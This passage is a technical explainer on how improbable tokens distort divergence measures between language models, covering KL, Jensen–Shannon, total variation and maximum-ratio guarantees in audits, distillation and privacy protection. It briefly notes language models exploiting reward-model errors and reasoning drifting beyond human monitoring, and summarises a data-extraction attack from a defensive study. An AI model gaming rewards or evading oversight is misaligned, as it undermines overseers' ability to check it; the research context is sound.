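# How improbable tokens distort divergence measures between language models

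## Comparing two language models by their next-token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each token that could come next in a text. Two models given the same text usually compute different probabilities, and a divergence measure summarizes the difference as one number. Researchers use these numbers, for example, to measure how far training has moved a model from its earlier version or to work out what the training changed.

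Nearly all possible next tokens are ones that neither model would ever produce. After "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to "Paris", but also to a closing bracket and to a fragment of a Finnish verb. Improbable tokens like these barely affect some divergence measures but determine the result of others. Their influence can be a distortion or the most interesting part of the comparison, depending on what a researcher wants to know.

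### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a numerical identifier (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). A model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes for 23 model families. Llama's vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens in 2023 to 202,048 in 2025. Among other recent models, Olmo 3 has 100,278 tokens, Phi-4-mini has 200,064 and Gemma 3 has 262,208.

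Some of these entries are reserved slots, padding or control tokens rather than text. Qwen 2.5, for example, has 22 control tokens in addition to its 151,643 regular ones, according to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026). The model still scores every entry at every step.

That raw score is the token's logit, written ℓ(x) for a token x. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

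p(x) = exp(ℓ(x)) / Σᵥ exp(ℓ(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. Plain softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token ends up at exactly zero. Lower c's score to −17 and its probability drops to about 1.5 in a billion. For practical purposes the model will never produce c, but the probability still has a logarithm (about −20), and that logarithm can enter a calculation. Some sampling rules, such as top-k, do set improbable tokens to zero, but they act after the model has computed its probabilities.

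A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Kadav and colleagues use this property to compress models. It is a small nuisance when comparing two models, since one model's logits may all be higher than the other's without any difference in behaviour.

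### The log ratio and the KL divergence

The audited model, p, is the model under examination, and the reference model, q, is the one it is compared with, often an earlier version of p. For a token x in a given context, the log ratio is log p(x) − log q(x). With natural logarithms, a log ratio of 0.69 means that p gives the token twice the probability that q does, and −2.3 means that p gives it a tenth of the probability that q does.

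A token's log ratio equals the difference between its logits in the two models plus a constant, which is the same for every token in that context. This follows from taking the logarithm of the softmax formula. So the token with the largest logit difference also has the largest log ratio. But the log ratio and the logit difference can have opposite signs, because a token's logit can go up from one model to the other while its probability goes down, if the other tokens' logits go up more.

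The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio when tokens come from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · [log p(x) − log q(x)]

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Swapping the models gives KL(q‖p), the average of log q(x) − log p(x) when tokens come from q. Neither can be negative, and both are zero only when the two distributions are identical. They are usually not equal to each other, though. Take a context in which only two tokens are possible:

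| Token | p | q | Log ratio | Term in KL(p‖q) | Term in KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.683 | 0.676 | −0.342 |
| "no" | 0.01 | 0.50 | −3.912 | −0.039 | 1.956 |
| Sum | | | | 0.637 | 1.614 |

The two calculations use the same log ratios, apart from their sign, but weight them differently. The audited model rarely answers "no", so the large log ratio for "no" contributes little to KL(p‖q). In KL(q‖p) it has a weight of one half and is the only positive term. If p's probability of "no" falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, KL(p‖q) rises only to 0.692 nats, just under its maximum in this example (the logarithm of 2), while KL(q‖p) rises to 3.912 nats and would keep growing without limit as that probability approached zero.

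KL(p‖q) is large when the audited model produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces, and KL(q‖p) is large when the audited model has stopped producing outputs that the reference model often produces. *ARMOR* (2026), which tracks both during reinforcement learning, attributes a training failure to this asymmetry. A penalty on KL(p‖q) does little to stop a model from collapsing onto a narrow set of "shortcut" answers if the reference model also produces those answers.

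The opposite direction has proved useful for studying forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured KL(q‖p) on the new task, where q is the model before training. A quadratic curve in the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classifying network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship for the same direction, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. In some cases, a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. A straight-line fit with that correlation accounts for about 27% of the variation. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the tasks and fits differ, but the relationship is probably much noisier in general than in the small network.

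The names of the two directions are inconsistent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the divergence with the trained model first "forward", while *ARMOR* calls the same quantity "reverse". Writing out the formula avoids the ambiguity.

### From one token to a whole text

A model writes a text one token at a time, so the probability of the text is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to a special token that ends the text. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log ratio of a whole text y is therefore the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

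log p(y) − log q(y) = Σₙ [log p(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁) − log q(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁)]

Average both sides over texts drawn from p. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts. On the right, hold the first n − 1 tokens fixed and average over the nth. By definition, that average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the contexts as well gives the chain rule:

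KL over whole texts = Σₙ E[ KL( p(· | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁…yₙ₋₁) ) ]

where E is the average over beginnings y₁…yₙ₋₁ drawn from p. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state the same identity as a sum over every possible beginning of a text, with a weight equal to the probability that p's text begins that way.

Suppose the table above describes the first token of a two-token text, and the models agree completely after "yes" but differ by 2 nats after "no". The total is 0.637 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.657 nats. The large disagreement after "no" adds only 0.02 nats because it is weighted by the probability of "no" under p, which is 0.01.

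The divergence at a single position is easy to compute exactly, with one sum over the vocabulary. Researchers estimate the divergence over whole texts from a sample, because an exact sum would have to cover infinitely many possible texts. They also tend to divide by length, since longer texts accumulate more divergence. Dividing by the number of tokens works when the models share a tokenizer. When they don't, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) divides by bytes instead. For example, a divergence of 1,000 nats on texts that average 972 bytes is 1.03 nats per byte, or 1.48 bits per byte.

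### What researchers use the comparisons for

One use of these divergences is to measure how far a model drifts during reinforcement learning. When the reward comes from a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences, the language model may exploit that second model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore subtract a multiple of KL(p‖q) from the reward, where q is usually the model from before this stage. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, worry about a different kind of drift. If training rewards only correct final answers, the written reasoning before them can become unreadable, so people can no longer monitor it. They define this drift as KL(q‖p), where q is now human language, and prove that it can grow without bound under such training. The proof depends on the direction of the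 divergence, because under their assumptions the number of possible texts is finite and human language gives each of them some probability, so KL(p‖q) would have a ceiling, as in the two-token example.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, can leave behaviours that ordinary tests miss. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these behaviours by running a model and its fine-tuned version over general web text. It records the tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then counts which tokens recur most often. For example, fine-tuning on documents about baking cakes may raise the logit of "cake" even in passages unrelated to cake. The auditor does not have to guess which question would reveal the behaviour. The ranking does not depend on a token's probability, so a token can rank first and still be far too improbable for the model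 to generate.

Auditors can also compare models without generating text, by scoring text written in advance. A text's log-likelihood under a model is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* reports log-likelihoods for 1,018 models on 10,000 short texts and treats each model's list of values as its coordinates on a map. After centring, the squared distance between two models approximates twice their KL divergence, if both models approximate the source of the texts well. If a model gives the texts a higher likelihood than its benchmark scores would suggest, the texts may have leaked into its training data.

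### Three meanings of "tail"

Papers in this area use "tail" for different things. The main subject here is the vocabulary tail, meaning the tokens to which both models give negligible probability in a given context. Kadav and colleagues sorted Phi-4-mini's vocabulary by probability at 8,176 positions in Wikipedia articles. On average, 98.75% of the vocabulary, or about 197,600 tokens, had a probability below one in a million, and together those tokens accounted for 0.196% of the total probability. Tokens with a probability of at least 1% accounted for 85%. These figures are for one model, but two versions of the same model will probably share most of their tail.

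Outlier positions are places in a text where the two models disagree far more than usual. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 32B with versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, at each position in competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% with another, SimpleRL. An average over such a text mostly reflects a small minority of its positions. An outlier position need not involve the vocabulary tail, since two models can disagree sharply about "yes" and "no" even when neither token is improbable.

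"Tail" can also refer to rare whole outputs. Amini and colleagues use it this way for the negative movie reviews that a model still occasionally writes after they fine-tuned it to write positive ones. A rare output can consist entirely of likely tokens. A text of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. For five hundred such tokens, the probability is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the probabilities of whole sequences "astronomically small". A calculation that excludes the vocabulary tail would still include such texts. Outlier positions and rare outputs are therefore separate problems from the vocabulary tail, and this report returns to them only where improbable tokens affect them.

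## How each measure weights improbable tokens

The vocabulary tail's influence on a divergence measure depends on how the measure weights each token. If all tokens have equal weight, the tail dominates the result because it contains nearly all of them. If each token is weighted by its probability, the tail usually matters little because its total probability is small.

### An example with 100,003 tokens

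Suppose a context has three plausible next tokens. The audited model p gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.0999, and gives each of 100,000 other tokens (the tail) a probability of one in a billion. The reference model q gives the three plausible tokens 0.60, 0.30 and 0.0999, half of the tail tokens 1.9 in a billion each, and the other half 0.1 in a billion each. In both models the tail's total probability is 0.0001, so either model would produce a tail token about once in 10,000 draws.

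The log ratios of the plausible tokens are 0.154, −0.405 and 0. In the tail, they are −0.642 for one half and 2.303 for the other. The models therefore disagree most on the tail tokens, which neither is likely to produce.

KL(p‖q) weights each log ratio by the token's probability under p. The plausible tokens contribute 0.70 × 0.154 − 0.20 × 0.405, or 0.0268 nats. The tail contributes 50,000 × 10⁻⁹ × (2.303 − 0.642), or 0.000083 nats, which is about 0.3% of the 0.0269-nat total. In an unweighted average of the absolute log ratios, the plausible tokens add 0.56 to the sum and the tail adds about 147,222, which is more than 99.999% of the total.

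Four other measures are common:

- The squared logit difference, averaged over the vocabulary after subtracting each model's mean logit, so that a constant added to all of one model's logits has no effect.
- Total variation, ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q.
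- The maximum log ratio, or Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the largest value of log p(x) − log q(x) for any token.

| Measure | Value | Tail's contribution | Tail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute log ratio | 1.472 | 1.472 | 99.9996% |
| Mean squared logit difference | 2.167 | 2.167 | 99.999% |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.0269 | 0.000083 | 0.31% |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.0292 | 0.000049 | 0.17% |
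| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.00697 | 0.000014 | 0.20% |
| Total variation | 0.1000 | 0.000045 | 0.045% |
| Maximum log ratio, p over q | 2.303 | 2.303 | all |
| Maximum log ratio, q over p | 0.642 | 0.642 | all |

The tail's share of the squared difference stays above 99.99% whatever constant is subtracted from the logits. The maximum log ratio comes from a single token, so it can't be divided into shares, but in both directions that token is in the tail. Among the plausible tokens alone, the maximum would be 0.154 for p over q and 0.405 for q over p.

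The unweighted measures can also rank pairs of models in the wrong order. Suppose q gave the three plausible tokens the same probabilities as p and differed only in the tail. Hardly anyone could tell the two models apart from their outputs, yet the mean absolute log ratio would be 1.472. If q instead had the same tail as p but swapped the probabilities of the top two tokens, it would usually give the other answer, yet the mean absolute log ratio would be 0.000025, nearly 60,000 times smaller. KL(p‖q) ranks the pairs as most people would expect, with 0.00008 nats for the first q and 0.63 nats for the second.

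The example somewhat understates how much improbable tokens can contribute to KL. Its tail has a total probability of 0.01%, whereas Kadav and colleagues found that tokens with probabilities below one in a million had an average total probability of 0.196% in Phi-4-mini. A tail of that size with the same log ratios would contribute about 0.0016 nats, or 6% of KL(p‖q). The share would be larger for two models that agree closely on the plausible tokens.

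### Unweighted comparisons in use

The problem appears in text generation as well as in audits. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) generates text by choosing the tokens whose log probability in a large model most exceeds their log probability in a small one. This is meant to keep the large model's knowledge while avoiding faults, such as repetition, that are worse in small models. In one example, about Barack Obama's birth, the right continuation is "1961", which has a probability of 0.1 in the large model. But "NetMessage" has the highest log ratio, 10.6, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token.

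An unweighted average can work well when the data already exclude improbable tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting when a company silently changes the model behind its service. The method repeatedly sends the prompt "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities that the service returns. It then averages each token's log probability and takes the mean absolute difference between two dates. All tokens count equally, but services return only the top 5 to 20. Applied to a whole vocabulary, the same formula would mostly measure differences among improbable tokens. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, and it separated changed from unchanged models better than two more expensive methods did.

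Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, limits each update using the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a token rising from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the usual limits of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, while a token falling from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet the second change contributes 0.095 to the total variation and the first only 0.005. The algorithm thus restrains small changes to the probabilities of rare tokens while permitting large changes to those of common ones. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with an estimate of the total variation, and training became more stable and efficient. They also found that the ratios of improbable tokens fluctuate when two programs run the same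 model, while total variation stays steady.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest repair is to weight words by their probability. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) defines a family of measures in which a parameter α sets the strength of this weighting. Replacing a word of probability p with a new word adds an amount proportional to p raised to the power α, so all words count equally at α = 0 and in proportion to their probability at α = 1. Take a vocabulary of 1,000 words in which the nth most frequent word has a probability proportional to 1/n. Replacing the most frequent word changes 13% of a text, as does replacing the 633 rarest, so the two changes are the same size at α = 1. At α = 0, the first is 0.1% of the maximum distance and the second is 63.3%.

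Comparing two language models also requires choosing which model's probabilities to use as weights. The table below shows the absolute log ratio multiplied by p's probability, q's probability, or the average of the two.

| Change to one token | p | q | Weight from p | Weight from q | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New in the audited model | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.14 | 0.0000001 | 0.07 |
| Dropped by the audited model | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
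| Rare in both, but 1,000 times likelier in p | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000007 | 0.000000007 | 0.000003 |

Weighting by one model's probabilities gives almost no weight to tokens that only the other model produces, as with the two directions of KL. Weighting by the average of the two models' probabilities includes both models' tokens, but gives these tokens half the weight they would get from the model that produces them. All three weightings give almost no weight to a token that has become much more likely but is still rare, although such a token may be the best clue to what a model learned in fine-tuning.

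KL(p‖q) can be substantial even when the token whose probability changed most contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose the reference model q begins a refusal with probability 0.30, and the audited model p does so with probability one in a million, with every other token's probability scaled up in proportion. KL(p‖q) is then 0.36 nats, but all of it comes from the other tokens, each of which has become 1.43 times as likely. The refusal token contributes −0.00001. An auditor who monitored KL(p‖q) would notice that the model had changed, but one who ranked tokens by their terms in KL(p‖q) would probably not discover that the change was in the refusal token.

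The same gap causes problems in distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's next-token distributions. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradient of KL(student‖teacher) with respect to each of the student's logits and shows that it is proportional to the student's probability for the token. If the teacher gives a token 0.30 and the student gives it 10⁻⁸, the gradient's magnitude is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷. With KL(teacher‖student) it is 0.30, the difference between the two probabilities. A student trained on KL(student‖teacher) therefore gets almost no direct signal about tokens that the teacher rates likely but the student gives almost no probability. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, add that KL(student‖teacher) makes students overconfident and matches the tail poorly.

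*ToDi* (2025) mixes the two directions of KL divergence separately for each token. It gives more weight to KL(teacher‖student) where the student's probability is too low and to KL(student‖teacher) where it is too high. This is a more flexible version of average weights, and it suits training, where both kinds of error need correcting. For an audit, reporting the two directions separately is probably clearer, since the difference between them shows whether the audited model has mainly gained or mainly lost behaviours.

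### When a weighted sum still fails

Probability weighting limits the influence of improbable tokens only if their log ratios are not too extreme. If a token has probability 10⁻⁴ in p and 10⁻³⁰ in q, its log ratio is 59.9 and it adds 0.006 nats to KL(p‖q). That is more than a fifth of the total divergence in the 100,003-token example.

The models do differ here, since p would produce the token about once in 10,000 draws and q essentially never would. But the size of the term depends on exactly how small q's probability is. If q gave the token 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁰, the term would be 0.0014 nats, less than a quarter as large. No realistic number of samples could distinguish those two versions of q, and log ratios involving such small probabilities are often noisy.

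KL divergence becomes infinite if even one word occurs in the first text but never in the second. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) calls it "brittle" for comparing texts for this reason. In language models, rounding or a sampling rule such as top-k can give a token zero probability and have the same effect.

Weighting by q removes the term but misses the token altogether. Weighting by the average of the two models' probabilities only halves the term. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each model with the average of the two. A model's probability for a token is at most twice that average, so no log ratio exceeds the logarithm of 2. The token above contributes 0.000035 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.00005 to the total variation, and lowering q's probability further would not noticeably change either figure.

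Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore limit how much improbable tokens can contribute. If a group of tokens has a total probability of 0.0001 in both models, it can add at most 0.0001 to the total variation and 0.00007 nats to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, however large the log ratios are. KL has no such limit. However, the bounded measures lose information about how severe a mismatch is, because they give almost the same value whether q produces a token once in a million draws or never.

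### The opposite complaint

Researchers who train small models often complain that KL gives improbable tokens too little weight. The complaint dates back at least to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another image the reverse. The ratio of these probabilities shows which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but the probabilities are so small that they barely affect the training objective.

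To give improbable classes more weight, Hinton and colleagues divided all logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution. At very high temperatures, the objective becomes the squared logit difference, with equal weight for every class. They warned that very low logits might be mostly noise, because ordinary training hardly constrains them. In their experiments, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. This suggests that small students learn better when they ignore the lowest logits.

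Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don’t Ignore the Tail*, bring the complaint to language models. They start by splitting the divergence from teacher to student exactly in two:

KL(teacher‖student) = KL_top + α · KL_tail

KL_top covers the teacher's K most probable tokens, with all other tokens merged into one bucket. KL_tail covers the remaining tokens, after each model's probabilities for those tokens are rescaled to sum to one. The factor α is the total probability the teacher gives to the remaining tokens.

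For the 100,003-token example, with p as the teacher and K = 3, the formula gives a KL_top of 0.027 nats and a KL_tail of 0.83 nats. The models disagree about 30 times more within the tail than over the plausible tokens, but α is 0.0001, so the disagreement within the tail adds almost nothing to the total.

Dasgupta and colleagues increase the tail's influence by changing its factor:

loss = KL_top + β · (α / ᾱ) · KL_tail

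Here ᾱ is the average of α over all positions in the text, and β is a setting that worked best at 2. The student also trains on ordinary next-token prediction. If every position in a text resembled the 100,003-token example, the tail's term would be 2 × 0.83, or 1.66 nats, which is 98% of the new divergence. In a text where α averaged 0.1, the tail at the same position would contribute 0.0017 nats, or 6% of the divergence there. The formula therefore gives most of the extra weight to positions where the teacher is unsure.

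They trained students on about 2 billion tokens (2.8 billion for the smallest) and tested them on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with K = 10 for the tail-aware loss.

| Teacher and student | KL(teacher‖student) | KL(student‖teacher) | Tail-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B to 1.2B | 45.6 | – | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B to 0.5B | 44.1 | – | 45.4 |
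| Phi-2 2.8B to 1.1B | 49.1 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B to 1.2B | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 45.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |

The gains are modest, at 1.2 to 2.2 points over KL(teacher‖student), but they occur in all five pairs. The students' probabilities were also slightly better calibrated across the whole vocabulary, while KL(student‖teacher) produced the worst calibration of any method. Surprisingly, students trained with the tail-aware loss had a lower ordinary KL on new text than students trained on KL itself.

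The results in mathematics are less even. With Phi-3 as the teacher and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the student, training on mathematical web pages raised the average over eight tests from 18.7 to 20.7 at K = 10. All of that gain came from the SAT, where the score rose from 16.7 to 37.5. The average of the other seven tests fell from 19.0 to 18.4. At K = 5, the average rose by about 0.9 points even without the SAT. After a further stage of training on worked solutions, scores improved more clearly, from 38.7 to 42.5 for TinyLlama at K = 5 and from 50.0 to 54.1 for Llama 2 7B at K = 20.

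This complaint and the case for discounting the tail mostly concern different tokens, so they conflict less than they seem to. Dasgupta and colleagues start the tail after the teacher's top K tokens, where K ranges from 1 to 20. With K = 1, the tail of the 100,003-token example has a total probability of 0.30, and 99.97% of that belongs to the second and third plausible tokens, which a student should certainly learn about. Even with a larger K, tokens within KL_tail count in proportion to the teacher's probability for them. In Phi-4-mini, tokens below one in a million have only about 1.3% of the combined probability of all tokens below 1%, and multiplying the whole group by a constant would not change that proportion.

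The best values of K support the same conclusion. In the general benchmarks, accuracy peaked at K = 5 or 10 and then levelled off or declined. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to α falling towards zero at positions where the teacher is confident, so that noisier, less certain positions supply more of the tail's term. Their results are therefore good evidence for taking a teacher's eleventh-ranked token into account, but provide little evidence about its hundred-thousandth.

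A training objective has to teach the student every useful distinction, including those that add almost nothing to the total divergence, whereas a summary of how differently two models behave should reflect what they are likely to produce. Leaving improbable tokens out of training can do harm. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) found that students drifted towards tokens that the objective didn't cover.

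### Guarantees that rest on the maximum ratio

For some purposes the maximum log ratio is the right measure even though a single improbable token can set its value. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work. They compare the model p with a "safe" model q that never had access to the work. If the maximum log ratio is k nats, then p gives each output at most eᵏ times the probability that q does. Adding up over any set of outputs E gives

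p(E) ≤ eᵏ · q(E)

The safe model would almost never reproduce the work by accident, so if k is small, p almost never will either. This property is called near access-freeness. It applies to one prompt at a time, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that it gives no guarantee against someone who tries many prompts.

A limit on KL gives much weaker protection than a limit on the maximum log ratio, because KL is an average and can be small even when a few outputs have enormous ratios. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026), the median 50-token excerpt from protected books has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁹·⁸ under the safe model. If the maximum log ratio is 100 nats, the other model's probability of producing that excerpt is at most about 10⁻²⁶, but if KL is 100 nats, it could be as high as 63%.

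Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction*, apply the idea to private data. The developer splits the sensitive examples into two halves and fine-tunes one model on each, so for every example, at least one model was not trained on it. An existing method, CP-Δ, combines the two models by taking the smaller probability for each token and rescaling the results to sum to one. The rescaling divides by 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation between the models. The combined model's probability for any token is therefore at most 1/(1 − TV) times either model's, and k is the logarithm of that factor.

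This guarantee covers every token, including the improbable ones, although k depends mainly on the probable ones. In the 100,003-token example, k is only 0.105, even though p and q differ by a factor of ten on half the tail. Memorization makes k much larger. If only one model has memorized a phone number, that model puts nearly all its probability on the next digit, and the total variation between the two models approaches one. For the worst 1% of prompts in one dataset, k was at least 11.6 nats, which allows a ratio of about 110,000, so the guarantee gives very little protection.

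Segal and colleagues reduce k by dividing each probability by the geometric mean of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. k then becomes half the mean absolute log ratio, after centring. A spike on one memorized token hardly affects an unweighted average over 32,000 tokens, and the 99th percentile of k fell to 0.98. However, the tail of improbable tokens now determines the guarantee. In the 100,003-token example, the change would raise k from 0.105 to 0.74.

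So they also remove most of the tail's differences. They keep each fine-tuned model's relative probabilities only for the m tokens with the highest value of p(x) times the relative log ratio between that model and its original version, and give every other token the original model's relative probability. This reduced the 99th percentile of k to 0.004. In the 100,003-token example, keeping only the three plausible tokens would reduce k from 0.74 to about 0.00003. The values of k are not perfectly comparable, because those for relative probabilities limit relative ratios, and the limit on ordinary ratios includes an extra factor for the geometric means.

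The attack results also differ widely. One attack targeted a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on invented names with ten-digit identity numbers. The attacker gave the model each name and asked for the number one token at a time, recovering 73% of the full numbers from an unprotected model, 15% with CP-Δ, 6% with relative probabilities, and less than 0.1% with both. With a version of CP-Δ that limits KL instead of the maximum ratio, the attacker recovered 34%, which fits that version's weaker guarantee. Another attack tried to guess the next token of memorized paper abstracts. It succeeded 46% of the time with both protections, only slightly less than the 50% with relative probabilities alone. On abstracts the model had never seen, it succeeded 38% of the time.

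Discarding the log ratios of all but 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the models still predicted the next token correctly about half the time. Keeping only one token reduced accuracy to 39%. This supports probability weighting as a way to find the changes that matter for ordinary use. The test is lenient, though, because next-token accuracy depends only on a model's top choice. The score also takes its weights from p, so it misses tokens that fine-tuning has suppressed. If a developer fine-tuned a model to stop using a certain word, the procedure could restore the word to its original probability.

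The guarantee also depends on a minimum probability. Segal and colleagues require every model to give each token a probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so that a tiny probability can't produce an enormous ratio. All the tail tokens in the 100,003-token example are below this minimum. Raising them to it would make the two tails identical and reduce the maximum log ratio of p over q from 2.303 to 0.154, the value for the most probable token.

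## Why log ratios of improbable tokens are unreliable

Setting a minimum probability of e⁻²⁰ removes all differences among probabilities below about 2 in a billion. This loses little information if the differences are mostly noise, and many of them probably are. An improbable token's log ratio depends partly on what the two models learned, but also on chance variation in training and on rounding error.

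### Probability left over from training

Training on text penalizes a model by the negative log probability it gave to each token that comes next. The penalty is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 13.8 nats if it was one in a million, and infinite if it was zero. A model can avoid very large penalties for unexpected tokens by spreading a little probability over the whole vocabulary.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, call this hedging and write a model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

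p(x) = λ · p*(x) + (1 − λ) · u(x)

Here p* is the true distribution of the next token, u is a nearly uniform distribution, and λ is close to 1. If a token can't follow the context, p*(x) is zero and only the hedge remains. Suppose 100,000 tokens are impossible in some context, and the audited model spreads 0.2% of its probability over them while the reference model spreads 0.1%. If u is uniform for both models, each of these tokens has a log ratio of 0.69, even though both models treat the same tokens as impossible. If each model's u can be up to 50% above or below uniform, the log ratios can range from −0.41 to 1.79.

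Hewitt and colleagues called the mixture an idealized assumption, which they used to explain why text improves when a sampling rule drops improbable tokens. Later evidence supports the hedge, but not the assumption that it is spread evenly over tokens. In Phi-4-mini, the 197,600 tokens that Kadav and colleagues found below one in a million had an average probability of about one in 100 million, which is a plausible size for a hedge. But in the *Contrastive Decoding* example, "NetMessage" was nearly 40,000 times less probable in the small model than in the large one. If the small model gave every implausible token such a low probability, the hedge would be negligible.

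Training also barely constrains how small a tiny probability should be. If a token never occurs in some context, lowering its probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces the average penalty there by less than a billionth of a nat, but changes the token's log ratio by 2.3 nats. Hinton and colleagues warned for this reason that very low logits might be mostly noise.

### Random seeds

If leftover probabilities are partly accidental, models trained the same way should disagree about them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such models disagree overall. They took five versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then computed the KL divergence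 between these versions at 4,662 positions in held-out text.

The versions started out with nearly uniform predictions and converged until about step 256, as they learned overall word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, when they began to use context, and slowly converged again after that. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started, although each had steadily become better at predicting text.

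The divergence settled at a fairly low value where the next token in the text was frequent, but where it was infrequent, the trained models diverged more than they had before any training. In a regression that also included part of speech and model size, the divergence at around step 256 was about 0.05 lower for each unit increase in log frequency. If the logarithm is natural, a token ten times as frequent would have a divergence about 0.12 lower. This difference is small compared with those between individual positions. In a sample of ordinary text, the divergence was 0.013 where the next token was "ptions", 0.41 for typical tokens such as "known", and 2.87 for "LEY".

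These figures are only indirect evidence about the vocabulary tail. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions by the token that came next, and KL gives tail tokens almost no weight, so the disagreement they measured was mostly about plausible tokens. The models probably don't agree better in the tail, where training constrains them less, but the study didn't test this. Seed differences are also a smaller problem when an auditor compares a model with its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's parameters.

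### Tokens that training rarely covers

Some tokens have poorly determined logits in every context because they hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, with its own algorithm and a smaller dataset, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains. A string can therefore be common enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token, yet be very rare in the model's. Such "glitch tokens" can make a model produce garbled text when they appear in its input. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing it by splitting the affected text into different tokens.

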